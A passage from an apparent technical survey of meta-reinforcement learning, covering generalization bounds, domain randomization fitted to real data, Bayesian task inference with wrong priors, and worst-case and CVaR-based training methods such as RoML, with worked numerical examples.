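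For a finite family, Tamar and colleagues avoid the exponential with a bound that depends on the probability of the rarest task. This bound is still very loose. With ten equally likely doors, ten tries and 90% confidence, it stays above the largest possible loss until the sample exceeds three million tasks, even with the best choice of λ. By comparison, it takes about 30 draws on average to see every door at least once.

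Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, need far fewer training tasks because they first estimate the task distribution and then train the best adaptive policy for that estimate. Let x be the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Any policy's average cost differs between the two distributions by at most x times the maximum cost. Under the true distribution, the average cost of the policy that is best for the estimate therefore exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2x times the maximum cost. For a finite family, the observed frequencies serve as the estimate. In the same door example, this bound becomes informative at about 110 training tasks. With about 10,600, it guarantees an average of at most one more failed try than the best policy would make.

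Observed frequencies don't work for a continuous parameter, since no value comes up twice. Rimon and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each training value and adds the curves together. Training then includes values between the sampled ones and slightly beyond them. If the true density is smooth, the error shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/(2+d)) for n tasks and d parameters. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 8 times as many tasks with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten. A completely unstructured family with two states, two actions and two possible costs already has 16 parameters by their count, so halving the error takes 262,144 times as many tasks.

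The method is therefore practical only when few parameters matter. Rimon and colleagues also analyse a version that first compresses the parameters to a few main directions. The exponent then depends on the number of these directions, but variation outside them leaves an error that more training tasks cannot remove.

Rimon and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that must find a goal on a half-circle, so a single number describes the task. The agent used VariBAD, an existing method that learns to infer the task from experience. One version also trained on "dream" tasks sampled from a density estimate over VariBAD's internal task descriptions. With 10 training goals, both versions did badly on 50 new ones. With 20 or 30 goals, the dream tasks gave a modest improvement, and with 40, plain VariBAD was already nearly optimal. At 40 tasks the theoretical bound is still far above the maximum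 cost, so for this simple family the theory greatly overstates how many tasks are necessary.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) bounds the gap between training and test returns by how much information the learned meta-policy retains about its training tasks, rather than by counting policies or parameters. For a fixed amount of information, this term shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training tasks. A second term measures the information each adapted policy retains about its own task. It does not shrink as n grows, and Liu concludes that some bias remains even with infinitely many tasks. This seems to be a limitation of the bound, because for any meta-policy fixed in advance, the average return over sampled tasks converges to the average over the distribution as the number of tasks grows.

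Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a few of them. If the extra training tasks are only weakly related to the test tasks, adding more of them can make the bound worse. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect unrelated tasks to help, but it does not prove that they do harm, because it is only an upper bound.

### Fitting the distribution to one real system

Sometimes the trainer cares about a single real system and already has recordings from it. These recordings can serve the same purpose as test-time practice, because they contain evidence about the task before the first episode that counts. Ordinary domain randomization draws the simulator's settings from broad ranges without using the recordings. Offline domain randomization fits the distribution of settings to the recordings, then trains on that distribution. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025),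 a survey, lists this approach among current ways to make simulators more useful for real robots.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that the fit converges. The data are transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. If p_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that next state under simulator settings ξ, the method chooses the Gaussian distribution over ξ that maximises

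Σ log E_ξ[p_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and E_ξ is the average over settings. As the data grow, the mean of the Gaussian approaches the real system's settings and its spread approaches zero. This convergence holds in probability, and with a further smoothness condition it holds with probability one. Neither theorem comes with a rate, so how much data a given accuracy requires remains unknown.

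The main assumption is that the real system lies in the simulator's family, meaning that some choice of settings reproduces its transition probabilities exactly. The recordings must also be informative. Recordings of a car driven only straight ahead at constant speed contain little information about its grip in a bend. The fit then converges to a set of distributions that match the recordings equally well, some of which may be badly wrong about that grip.

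If no simulator settings match the real system, the fit approaches the best available approximation. Fickinger and colleagues show that a policy trained in the fitted simulator has a real-world loss of at most its loss in that simulator plus 2T²Δ, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between real and simulated next-state probabilities. Their theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2. For 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, a Δ of only 0.005 makes the added term 100, the most the agent could earn. A close fit to the recordings doesn't ensure a small Δ, because Δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that never occur in the recordings.

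### When test tasks come from a different distribution

Apart from Liu's analysis, all the bounds above for sampled training tasks assume that the test task comes from the training distribution. Ye and colleagues call distribution shift an open problem. Some of the proofs, including those for OMERM and the density-estimation approach, still yield a guarantee if the shift is small. Let t be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The shift changes any policy's average return by at most t times the maximum return. A policy that was best for the training distribution therefore falls short of the best policy for the test distribution by at most 2t times the maximum return, plus whatever error training left.

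The guarantee quickly becomes too loose to be useful. In the earlier example, where doors 1 and 4 swap probabilities of 70% and 10%, t is 0.6 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Yet an agent that keeps searching in the old order makes, on average, only 1.8 more failed tries than necessary.

Agents that approximate the best policy can be more sensitive to a wrong task distribution. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies Thompson sampling on bandits when the agent starts from the wrong distribution. Over H tries, this error reduces the agent's total reward by at most 2H²t times the range of rewards, and for the worst distributions the growth with H² is unavoidable. With t = 0.01, the bound reaches the maximum possible loss at 50 tries. Over very long deployments, the starting distribution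 matters less, provided it gives the true task some probability.

Liu's bound includes a term for the shift between training and test tasks, √(2·KL) times the maximum return, which more training tasks do not reduce. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution. Once KL reaches ½, the term is at least as large as the maximum return and is therefore uninformative. KL is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar the test tasks are. It is infinite whenever training includes a task that cannot occur at test time, even if that task does no harm. Yet it is only 0.92 when training covers four doors and testing covers all ten, although six of the ten test tasks are new.

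PCE depends on the collected policies still covering the test task. If no task becomes more than r times as common as in training, the average loss from uncovered tasks grows by at most a factor of r. An out-of-support task may have no suitable policy in the set. In that case, the agent drops one policy after another, and the algorithm does not specify what to do when none are left. Regularization doesn't help with such tasks either. Tamar and colleagues point out that if the test task leads to states that were unreachable in training, nothing can be guaranteed about the policy's performance there.

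## Task parameters that are given, inferred or hidden at test time

How well an agent can do on a new task also depends on whether it receives the task's parameters, infers them from experience, or must use one policy for every task. Researchers in contextual reinforcement learning study this directly and call the parameters the context.

### Three agents in one family

Over 100 episodes of the earlier example with ten equally likely doors, an agent that receives the door number has no regret, and one that searches averages 4.5 failed tries. A policy that depends only on the current state opens the right door in a tenth of its episodes on average, so its regret is 90.

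| Agent | Its action depends on | What it can be held to | Average regret, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the parameters | State and parameters | The best policy for the task | 0 |
| Infers them | State and experience in this task | The Bayes-optimal policy | 4.5 |
| Single policy for all tasks | State | The best single policy on average | 90 |

More information never lowers the best return an agent can achieve, because the agent can ignore what it doesn't need. However, training may not find the policy that achieves this return.

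Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) built all three kinds of agent for robot control in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* The "Oracle" received the simulator's true parameters, the "Agnostic" agent received only the current state, and the others estimated the context from a sample of transitions. The estimating agents beat the agnostic one in every setting, including a real robot arm pushing a box to a target. The Oracle could run only in simulation, because the exact friction of a real table isn't known.

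Iannotta and colleagues compared training the estimator to match the true parameters, to help predict the next state, and to raise the policy's return. None of the three was best everywhere, possibly because parameters differ in how much they matter. Beck and colleagues point out that an agent needs to identify only the variations that change the best policy, so an estimator that reproduces every parameter may be trained partly on some that make no difference.

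### What a told agent can promise

An agent that receives the task parameters can aim for the best policy in each task, but it still has to generalize to parameter values it never saw in training. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) prove a guarantee for an agent that trains in a single context c₀, such as a friction of 0.5. They assume the agent observes how each next state and reward would change if the friction changed slightly. The agent uses these rates of change to convert every recorded transition into an approximate one for a nearby friction c, and also trains on the converted transitions.

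For a fixed, smooth policy, the error in the estimated values is at most proportional to |c − c₀|², so the error bound at a friction of 0.7 is about four times the bound at 0.6. The trained policy is within 2δ + 2ε of the best policy in every context considered if the error stays below δ for all smooth policies, training comes within ε of the best policy for the approximate problem, and some equally smooth policy comes within ε of the best in the true problem.

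The conditions are strict. When transitions are deterministic, the discount factor γ must satisfy

γ < 1 / [(D + D₂|c − c₀|)(1 + L)],

where D measures how strongly the next state depends on the current state, the action and the context, D₂ measures how quickly that dependence changes, and L is how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its input. A common choice of γ is 0.99. If D is 1, then L must be below about 0.01, so the theorem covers only policies that barely react to anything. Chapman and colleagues nevertheless report that the method generalizes about as well as domain randomization in simulated control problems, which the theorem does not explain.

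Giving an agent the task parameters can even worsen its performance. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, trained agents with and without access to the context and tested them inside and outside the training range. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the training runs.

| Simulated task | What varied | Told | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
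| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Pole length | 429 | 410 |
| BipedalWalker (walking) | Position of a payload | 31 | 92 |
| CarRacing (driving from images) | Sideways position of a payload | −86 | 104 |

The difference for CartPole is small compared with the spread between runs. CarRacing had only five runs per condition, and the middle half of scores for agents that weren't told the context ranged from −59 to 379. For the walker, Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect overfitting to the three fixed contexts used in training. An agent that sees the context value can learn a separate response to each of the three, whereas one that doesn't must find behaviour that works for all of them.

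Varying the context during each training episode raised the score of the walker agent that was given the context to 151. The racing agent given the context still failed, scoring −35, while the best one without it reached 592. Mráz and Biedenkapp picked the best of many training schedules using the same scores they report, so these results are probably somewhat too high. Agents given the context could have ignored it and matched the others, so their lower scores must come from training, not from the information itself.

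### From experience to a belief

An agent that has to infer its task starts with a prior, which is a probability for each task before it has any experience. After each step, it multiplies the probability of every task by the chance that this task gave to what just happened, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

b′(i) = b(i) · p_i(s′, r | s, a) / Σ_j b(j) · p_j(s′, r | s, a).

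Here b(i) is the belief in task i before the step, b′(i) is the belief after it, and p_i(s′, r | s, a) is the probability in task i of moving to state s′ with reward r.

Suppose a robot is on one of two equally likely floors, where it slips with probability 0.1 or 0.3 per step. The robot slips once. Multiplying each floor's prior probability by its slip probability gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the belief in the more slippery floor rises to 75%. If the robot doesn't slip on the next step, the products are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, and the belief falls to 70%. The order of the two steps doesn't affect the result. Identify-then-Commit permanently removes a candidate after one comparison, whereas Bayes' rule only lowers its probability, so later evidence can raise it again.

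The agent can treat its physical state s and its belief b about which task it is in as a single enlarged state (s, b). The probability of each next state and reward is its average over tasks, weighted by the belief, and the agent then updates the belief by Bayes' rule. This enlarged problem is an MDP, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the policy with the highest expected return in it is the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy needs no other memory, because the belief contains all the information in the agent's history about which task it is in.

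The enlarged problem is difficult because of its size. The belief is one number for two tasks, nine numbers for ten tasks, and a probability curve for a continuous parameter such as friction. Beck and colleagues write that exact planning over such states is intractable for all but the simplest problems.

### Three learned approximations

The policy in **RL²** contains a recurrent neural network that updates an internal memory after every step from the latest state, action and reward. Training adjusts the whole network to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a task. RL² does not represent the belief explicitly, but its memory could in principle encode it, because the history is enough to compute the belief. Beck and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that agents trained this way become Bayes-optimal on bandits.

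Longer searches are harder to learn. A robot cook benefits from searching the cupboards only if it can already cook with what it finds, but it can learn to cook only after it has found the ingredients. Training on the return alone therefore provides little signal for learning either skill.

PEARL represents the task by a latent code, which is a short list of numbers. A neural network turns each transition into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and PEARL multiplies these distributions. As with Bayes' rule, the order of the transitions doesn't affect the product. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one code from the product and acts as if it were correct, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with states.

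Exploring by sampling one guess about the task per episode can be wasteful. In an example from Beck and colleagues, a robot has to find a stove somewhere along a curved counter. A Bayes-optimal robot walks along the counter until it finds the stove. A robot that samples one guess per episode walks to a single spot, then starts over from its starting point in the next episode and tries another.

A product of Gaussians is always narrower than each of its factors, even if they disagree. For example, multiplying a Gaussian centred on 0 by another centred on 10, each with variance 1, gives a Gaussian centred on 5 with variance 0.5. PEARL's distribution over the task code therefore narrows with every transition, even if no single task could have produced all the transitions.

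**VariBAD** also uses a latent code, but gives the policy the mean and variance of the code's distribution along with the current state. This distribution is an approximate belief about the task, so the agent can act differently when the task is uncertain. A recurrent network updates the distribution after every step. During training, a second network predicts the rewards and next states of the whole run, past and future, from the current code. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize total reward.

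Passing the uncertainty to the policy matters because an average of several possible tasks may not be a possible task. If the goal lies somewhere on a circle, the average of its possible positions is the centre, which is not a possible position. Beck and colleagues note that a policy trained only with true goal positions has no defined behaviour for such an input. The estimators that Iannotta and colleagues compare produce a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, although their policies train on those estimates.

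### Why the best exploration depends on the prior

According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving uncertainty exceeds the expected cost of the action.

A small example turns this into a formula. An agent has H tries. A safe action always pays 0.5. A risky action pays 1 every time in some tasks and 0 every time in the others, and the agent's prior probability that it pays is q. One try settles the question. Trying the risky action first, then keeping whichever action is better, earns

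qH + (1 − q)(H − 1)/2

on average, while playing safe throughout earns H/2. Exploring is better when q is greater than 1/(H + 1). With one try, the risky action must be more likely than not to pay. With nine tries, a probability above 10% is enough, and with 99 tries, 1%. If the first try doesn't count, exploring is worthwhile for any q above zero.

A mistaken prior can therefore stop the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the risky action gives a reward in 20% of tasks, but the agent's prior is 5%. With nine tries, the agent always takes the safe action and earns 4.5, while an agent with the correct prior earns 5 on average. The safe action gives 0.5 on every try in both kinds of task, so the cautious agent never sees evidence against its prior.

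### Near-certainty about the wrong task

An agent can also go wrong when it has plenty of evidence. Suppose the training floors slip with probability 0.1 or 0.3, equally often, and the test floor slips with probability 0.6. The robot slips 12 times in 20 steps. The odds in favour of 0.3 over 0.1 are then

(0.3/0.1)¹² × (0.7/0.9)⁸ ≈ 71,000 to 1.

The agent now wrongly gives the 0.3 floor a probability above 99.99%. Like Identify-then-Commit, Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so the result doesn't reflect how badly both fit. Twelve or more slips in 20 steps would happen about once in 200 runs on the 0.3 floor and about once in 17 million on the 0.1 floor. If the robot keeps slipping at the same rate, the odds in favor of the 0.3 floor grow by a factor of about 71,000 every 20 steps, so more experience doesn't correct the error.

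The error matters if it changes what the robot does. Suppose a short route takes one step to cross and gives a reward of 10, minus 20 for each slip, while a detour always gives 3. At the believed slip rate of 0.3, the short route's expected reward is 4, so the robot takes it. At the true rate of 0.6, the expected reward is −2, so the robot averages 5 less per crossing than it would on the detour. A safety check that relied on the same belief would have the same error.

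Simply comparing predictions with results would reveal the problem, since the robot expected 6 slips and had 12. If the prior had given a 1% chance to a floor with a slip probability of 0.6, and split the rest equally between the other two floors, the robot's belief in the 0.6 floor would have reached about 48% after these 20 steps and 98% after 20 more like them. But this prior would be available only if the designer had thought to include such a floor.

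Learned codes can be misleading in the same way. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the SimBelief method and plots its task beliefs for ten tasks outside the training distribution, in which a simulated cheetah must run at a new speed or a point robot must reach a goal on a larger semicircle. SimBelief separates these tasks more clearly in the plots than the methods it is compared with. This is evidence that the codes distinguish new tasks from one another, but not that the agent can recognize the tasks as new or that its policy can use the codes well. Some methods therefore also train on codes that no training task would produce.

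### What a wrong prior can cost

For Thompson sampling on bandits, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues from the previous section is

|R − R′| ≤ 2H² · t · B,

where R and R′ are its expected total rewards over H tries on the same tasks with the true and the wrong prior, t is the total variation distance between the two priors, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions.

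Averaged over the histories that the agent might see, the wrong prior changes the agent's belief at each step by at most 2t. Thompson sampling acts on a random draw from the belief, so the chance that it chooses a different action at a given step is also at most 2t, and the chance of at least one different choice over H steps is at most 2Ht. A different choice can affect everything that follows and reduce the total reward by up to HB, so the expected loss is at most 2H²Bt, which grows with the square of H.

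The same bound holds for tasks with states, where H counts steps and B bounds the range of expected reward per step. For algorithms that base each action on n draws from the belief, the bound grows by a factor of n. The bound doesn't cover every Bayesian agent, because some react abruptly to small changes in belief. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the Bayes-optimal agent with nine tries switches completely as q passes 10%. The previous section's simpler bound for small shifts still applies to that agent, with a loss of at most 2tHB.

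A construction by Simchowitz and colleagues shows that the reward lost to a wrong prior can grow as H². One of very many ordinary doors pays nearly 1. There is also a special door, which pays 1 with a small probability ε. Otherwise it pays almost nothing, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary door pays. Thompson sampling with the true prior opens the special door with probability about ε at each step, and once it has done so, it collects nearly the full reward. If a wrong prior rules out the special door being best, Thompson sampling never opens it and never learns where the reward is. The two priors differ by only ε, but the difference in reward is about εH²/2, or about 5 for H = 100 tries and ε = 0.001.

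This example also shows a weakness of the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent would open the special door first to gain information, and would earn about 99. Thompson sampling with the correct prior earns only about 5, because it opens a door only when it guesses that door is the best. The bound compares the algorithm with itself under a better prior, so a small gap doesn't imply that either version does well.

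When the two distributions have no task in common, t is 1 and the bound is 2H²B. No agent can lose more than HB, so the bound is uninformative. In the slip example, with H = 20, it allows a loss of 800B when the maximum is 20B. Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart the tasks are. If training includes only a slip rate of 0.3, t is 1 whether the test floor has a rate of 0.301 or 0.6, although the change to 0.301 would hardly affect the robot.

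Without overlap, the belief may be undefined. If an agent trained on doors 1 to 4 finds all four empty, it has observed something that is impossible under every task in its prior, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow any belief in this case and suggest returning to the prior by default, which would make the agent start searching the same four doors again.

If the agent can estimate the prior from training tasks, the bound indicates how many it needs. For bandits with success-or-failure rewards and a standard family of priors, Simchowitz and colleagues show that a number of tasks proportional to 1/t² is enough to reduce the error in the estimated prior to t. To keep the guaranteed loss constant as the task length H grows, t must shrink like 1/H². The number of tasks therefore grows like H⁴, so doubling the length of each task multiplies the number of tasks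 by 16.

The details of the prior can matter in practice too. In one simulation, agents had ten tries on six actions whose rewards were correlated in two groups of three. An agent that learned both the average rewards and the correlations from 5,000 exploration tasks did about as well as one that had the true prior. When an agent learned the averages but assumed the actions were independent, its performance levelled off well below that of the agent with the true prior.

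### When there is little left to infer

Experiments often randomize the parameters of a simulator to find out whether an agent benefits from inferring them. This works only if the current state doesn't already reveal the answer. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose to measure what is left to infer, which they call predictive headroom:

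average of KL( T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ).

T_θ is the distribution of the next state when the parameters θ are known. T̄ is the best prediction of the next state from the current state and action alone, and it averages over the parameters that remain plausible given that state and action. Headroom is an average over the states, actions and parameters in the collected data, and it is zero if knowing the parameters would not improve the prediction of the next state.

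Smirnov and colleagues compare headroom with two reference values. One measures how much the parameters change the next state across a fixed set of states and actions. The other measures the same thing at the states that the agent actually visits. Both ignore what the state itself reveals about the parameters. They tested three simple environments:

- In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a small grid.
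- In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9.
- In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point.

| Environment | Effect at fixed states | Effect at visited states | Predictive headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three, but for different reasons. In Resistance, the parameter has little effect on the next step, since a single success or failure is weak evidence about a failure rate. In Wind and Attractor, the parameters have a large effect, but the current state contains evidence about them that a policy without memory can use. The wind gradually carries the agent to one side of the grid, so the agent's position indicates the wind's direction. In Attractor, the point picks up speed towards the hidden corner, so its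 position and velocity indicate which corner it is.

Resetting the state removes these traces. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the Wind agent to a random position and direction every ten steps, without changing the wind, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. With resets every two steps, it reached 0.723. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, which suggests that the velocity carries much of the evidence. Resets also change which states the agent visits, and the experiment doesn't fully separate this effect from the removal of the traces.

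A benchmark can therefore randomize its parameters widely and still not test inference. If a memoryless agent does as well as VariBAD on such a benchmark, inference may be unnecessary there, and the result is not evidence that the agent would do well when the state reveals nothing about the parameters. A gain from adding an inference module is also ambiguous because, as Smirnov and colleagues point out, the module can make learning easier even when headroom is low. The advantage that Iannotta and colleagues measured may therefore not come entirely from information missing from the state.

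These measurements all come from uniformly random actions in three synthetic environments, whereas a trained policy would visit different states. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. They also measured only one-step prediction, and small differences can add up over a long plan. Better prediction does not always lead to better decisions either. In Resistance, the shortest route to the goal is best whatever the failure rate, so an agent gains nothing from knowing that rate.

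Of the three agents from the start of this section, the best inferring agent can't earn more reward than the best told agent or less than the best single policy, so the gap between the told agent and the single policy is the most that inference could add. If that gap is close to zero, the benchmark can't show whether an agent infers its task well. However, experiments measure trained agents, not the best possible ones. In the walking and racing tasks of Mráz and Biedenkapp, the measured gap was negative, which means there was a problem with training and the value of inference remains unknown.

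## Training for hard tasks and for a bounded shift

A meta-policy with a high average return can still do badly on some of the tasks it trained on. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) used PEARL to train a simulated four-legged robot to run at target velocities drawn evenly from a fixed range. The robot came much closer to the best possible return at low speeds than at high ones. If fast targets became more common at test time, its average return would fall, even though it had trained on them.

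One remedy is to change the training objective to focus on the single worst task, the worst few per cent of tasks, or the worst task distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This usually lowers return somewhat on ordinary tasks. It also doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance, because a training run can fall short of its objective.

### The worst training task

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns starting parameters for a neural network, chosen so that one step of gradient descent on a few examples adapts the network to a new task. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replace MAML's average loss over the training tasks with the largest loss:

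min_w max_i F_i(w),

where w stands for the starting parameters and F_i(w) is the average loss on task i after the adaptation step. They study supervised learning, but the same objective makes sense in reinforcement learning.

The largest loss on any task is also the largest average loss under any set of task frequencies, because the worst frequencies put all the weight on the worst task. If w keeps this loss low, it therefore also keeps the average loss low under every in-support shift. To find such a w, the algorithm gives each task a weight, then repeatedly moves weight towards tasks with high losses and adjusts w to reduce the weighted loss.

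Collins and colleagues prove that this converges to within ε of the optimum in on the order of 1/ε² steps if every F_i is convex. Neural network losses are generally not convex. For these, they prove only that it reaches a point where small changes to w no longer help much, after about 1/ε⁵ steps. Such a point can still be a poor solution.

They also prove a bound on the loss for new tasks that are mixtures of training tasks. This loss is at most the largest training loss plus an error that shrinks as the number of examples per task grows. If training used doors 1 to 4, a task that picks one of these doors at random is a mixture, but a task that uses door 7 is not.

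In one experiment, each task was an alphabet, and the network had to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after seeing five examples of each. Some alphabets were much more common in training than others. MAML reached 50.3% accuracy on its worst training alphabet, and the robust version reached 94.6%. Average accuracy, weighted by training frequency, fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. On 20 new alphabets, the worst accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.2% and the mean from 80.0% to 87.6%. The theorem doesn't explain the gains on new alphabets, since a new alphabet is not a mixture of old ones.

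### The task with the largest avoidable loss

The worst return is a poor target when some tasks are hard for every policy. Suppose the best possible return is 1 on task A and 10 on task B, and the current policy achieves 1 on A and 6 on B. Task A has the lower return, but the policy can improve only on task B. Lin and colleagues therefore minimize the largest suboptimality gap, which is the best possible return on a task minus the return the agent achieves there.

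Their method, AdMRL, needs a parameterized family that the trainer knows in advance. All tasks share the same transition probabilities and differ only in the reward function, whose formula the trainer knows. The agent also receives the task's parameters ψ at test time. Training improves a shared model of the transitions:

1. Take a task ψ and compute the policy that is best for it according to the current model.
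2. Run this policy in the real environment, then use the new data to improve the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal for ψ.
3. Estimate the gap between the returns of the policies from steps 1 and 2.
4. Change ψ slightly in the direction that increases the gap, keep it within the family, and return to step 1.

Step 4 is the difficult one. Changing ψ changes the rewards, but it also changes which policy the model recommends. Retraining a policy for every small change would be slow, so Lin and colleagues use the implicit function theorem. At the best policy parameters θ, the slope of the model's predicted return R is zero. If ψ changes, θ must move just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

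dθ/dψ = −(∂²R/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²R/∂θ∂ψ.

For example, if R = −(θ − 2ψ)², the two second derivatives are −2 and 4, so dθ/dψ is 2, which is correct because the best θ is always 2ψ.

AdMRL has no theorem about robustness. The formula assumes that each task has a unique best policy in the model. Even with exact slopes, step 4 could stop at a task whose gap is larger than its neighbours' but not the largest in the family.

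Lin and colleagues compared AdMRL with versions that drew training tasks at random. After 20 training tasks, AdMRL had a smaller worst-case gap on a grid of test tasks, and its advantage was clear in a family with 18 reward parameters. It also outperformed MAML and PEARL with at most 0.8 million training samples, compared with 80 million for MAML and 2.5 million for PEARL. That comparison favours AdMRL, because only AdMRL can plan with the test task's reward function before acting. The comparison with random task selection is fairer, though it rests on few runs.

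Lin and colleagues write that robustness to a shift is "challenging, if not impossible" when the family of test tasks is unknown. If the trainer has only a random sample of tasks, the worst task in the family may not resemble any task in the sample.

### CVaR and the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks, a less extreme measure than the worst case. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, and a meta-policy returns 10 on eight of them, 4 on the ninth and 0 on the tenth. Its mean return is 8.4, its CVaR at level 0.2 is 2, and its minimum is 0. If the return on the tenth task can't be improved, the minimum stays at 0 however much the others improve, but raising the return on the ninth task from 4 to 9 would still lift the CVaR from 2 to 4.5.

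CVaR also measures robustness to a shift, because the tail is itself a task distribution, as *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) points out. CVaR at level α equals the lowest average return over all distributions in which no task is more than 1/α times as likely as in training. In the example, each task's probability can rise from 10% to at most 50%. The worst such distribution splits all the probability between the ninth and tenth tasks, and its average is 2. A known CVaR therefore guarantees a minimum average return for in-support shifts of this size. It gives no guarantee for tasks outside the training support, because a task with zero probability in training also has zero probability in all of these distributions.

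### Why the gradient stays unbiased

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies CVaR to meta-reinforcement learning. Its main theorem concerns the policy gradient, an estimate from sampled runs of how small changes to a policy would change its return. These estimates are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline from each observed return, usually a prediction by a second network called a critic.

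When the objective is the average return, the baseline does not bias the estimate. The probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 1 under every policy, so when the policy changes, the changes in these probabilities sum to 0. A constant baseline multiplies this sum, so its expected contribution to the estimate is also 0.

The argument does not hold in ordinary reinforcement learning, which applies CVaR to runs of a single task. The tail then consists of the worst runs, and their probabilities depend on the policy. When the policy changes, the changes in probability within the tail need not sum to 0, so the choice of baseline affects the expected gradient estimate. Only the return at the edge of the tail is a baseline that gives the correct gradient. Other baselines can bias the estimate so badly that it points in the opposite direction.

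In meta-reinforcement learning, the tail consists of tasks, and the agent's policy has no effect on how often each task occurs. Within each hard task, training counts every outcome, including the good ones, so the probabilities again sum to 1. The theorem states that

gradient of CVaR_α = average gradient of V_τ over all tasks τ with V_τ ≤ q_α,

where V_τ is the policy's expected return in task τ and q_α is the return at the edge of the tail. Tasks may enter or leave the tail as the policy changes. But those that cross the edge all have a return of about q_α, so exchanging them doesn't affect the gradient.

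The theorem assumes that the trainer knows which tasks are in the tail. In practice, the trainer must estimate each V_τ from sampled runs, and Greenberg and colleagues use only one run per task in their experiments. A task may then enter the estimated tail because of one unlucky run. Selecting tasks this way partly selects for bad runs, which brings back some of the bias the theorem rules out. Even an unbiased gradient doesn't ensure that training finds the policy with the highest CVaR.

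### RoML and its sampler

The theorem leads to an algorithm, CVaR-ML, which draws a batch of tasks, runs the meta-policy on each and trains only on the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, this discards 95% of the data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing tasks only from the worst fraction would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its value under CVaR-ML. But which tasks are worst is unknown and changes as the policy improves.

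Their second algorithm, RoML (Robust Meta RL), learns to sample from the tail approximately. It uses the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events, and needs a task distribution with adjustable parameters φ. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the current distribution.
2. Run the meta-policy once on each task and train it on all of these runs.
3. Give each task a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the current one. Use these weights to estimate q_α for the original distribution.
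4. Select the tasks with returns below q_α. If they make up less than a fraction β of the batch, select the worst fraction β instead.
5. Choose the φ that makes the selected tasks most probable, using the same weights, and start the next round with it.

In one of the paper's test problems, an agent can reach its goal by a short bridge, which rain makes slippery, or by a longer, safer route. The intensity of the rain varies between tasks and has an exponential distribution. If the mean intensity is 1 and heavier rain always lowers the return, the worst 1% of tasks have intensities above 4.6, with an average of 5.6.

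With β = 0.2 and large batches, the sampler first selects the wettest fifth of tasks, those with an intensity above 1.6, which average 2.6. It draws the next batch from an exponential distribution with that mean. The wettest fifth now starts at 4.2 and averages 5.2 after weighting. In the third round, far more than a fifth of the tasks are above 4.6, so the sampler selects exactly these and settles at a mean of 5.6. About 44% of the training tasks now come from the original worst 1%. The rest have lighter rain because an exponential distribution always includes low values.

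RoML therefore trains on a distribution that only approximates the tail, so the gradient theorem does not strictly apply. How good the approximation is depends on the adjustable family of distributions. For example, if both very light and very heavy payloads are hard, a distribution with a single peak can't concentrate on both. The method may also work poorly when neighbouring parameter values have nothing in common, as with door numbers.

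The trainer must know the original task distribution to compute the weights, and must be able to choose training tasks. Choosing tasks is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere, for instance by deciding which roads a car trains on and when. It isn't possible with a fixed collection of past tasks.

### What RoML achieved

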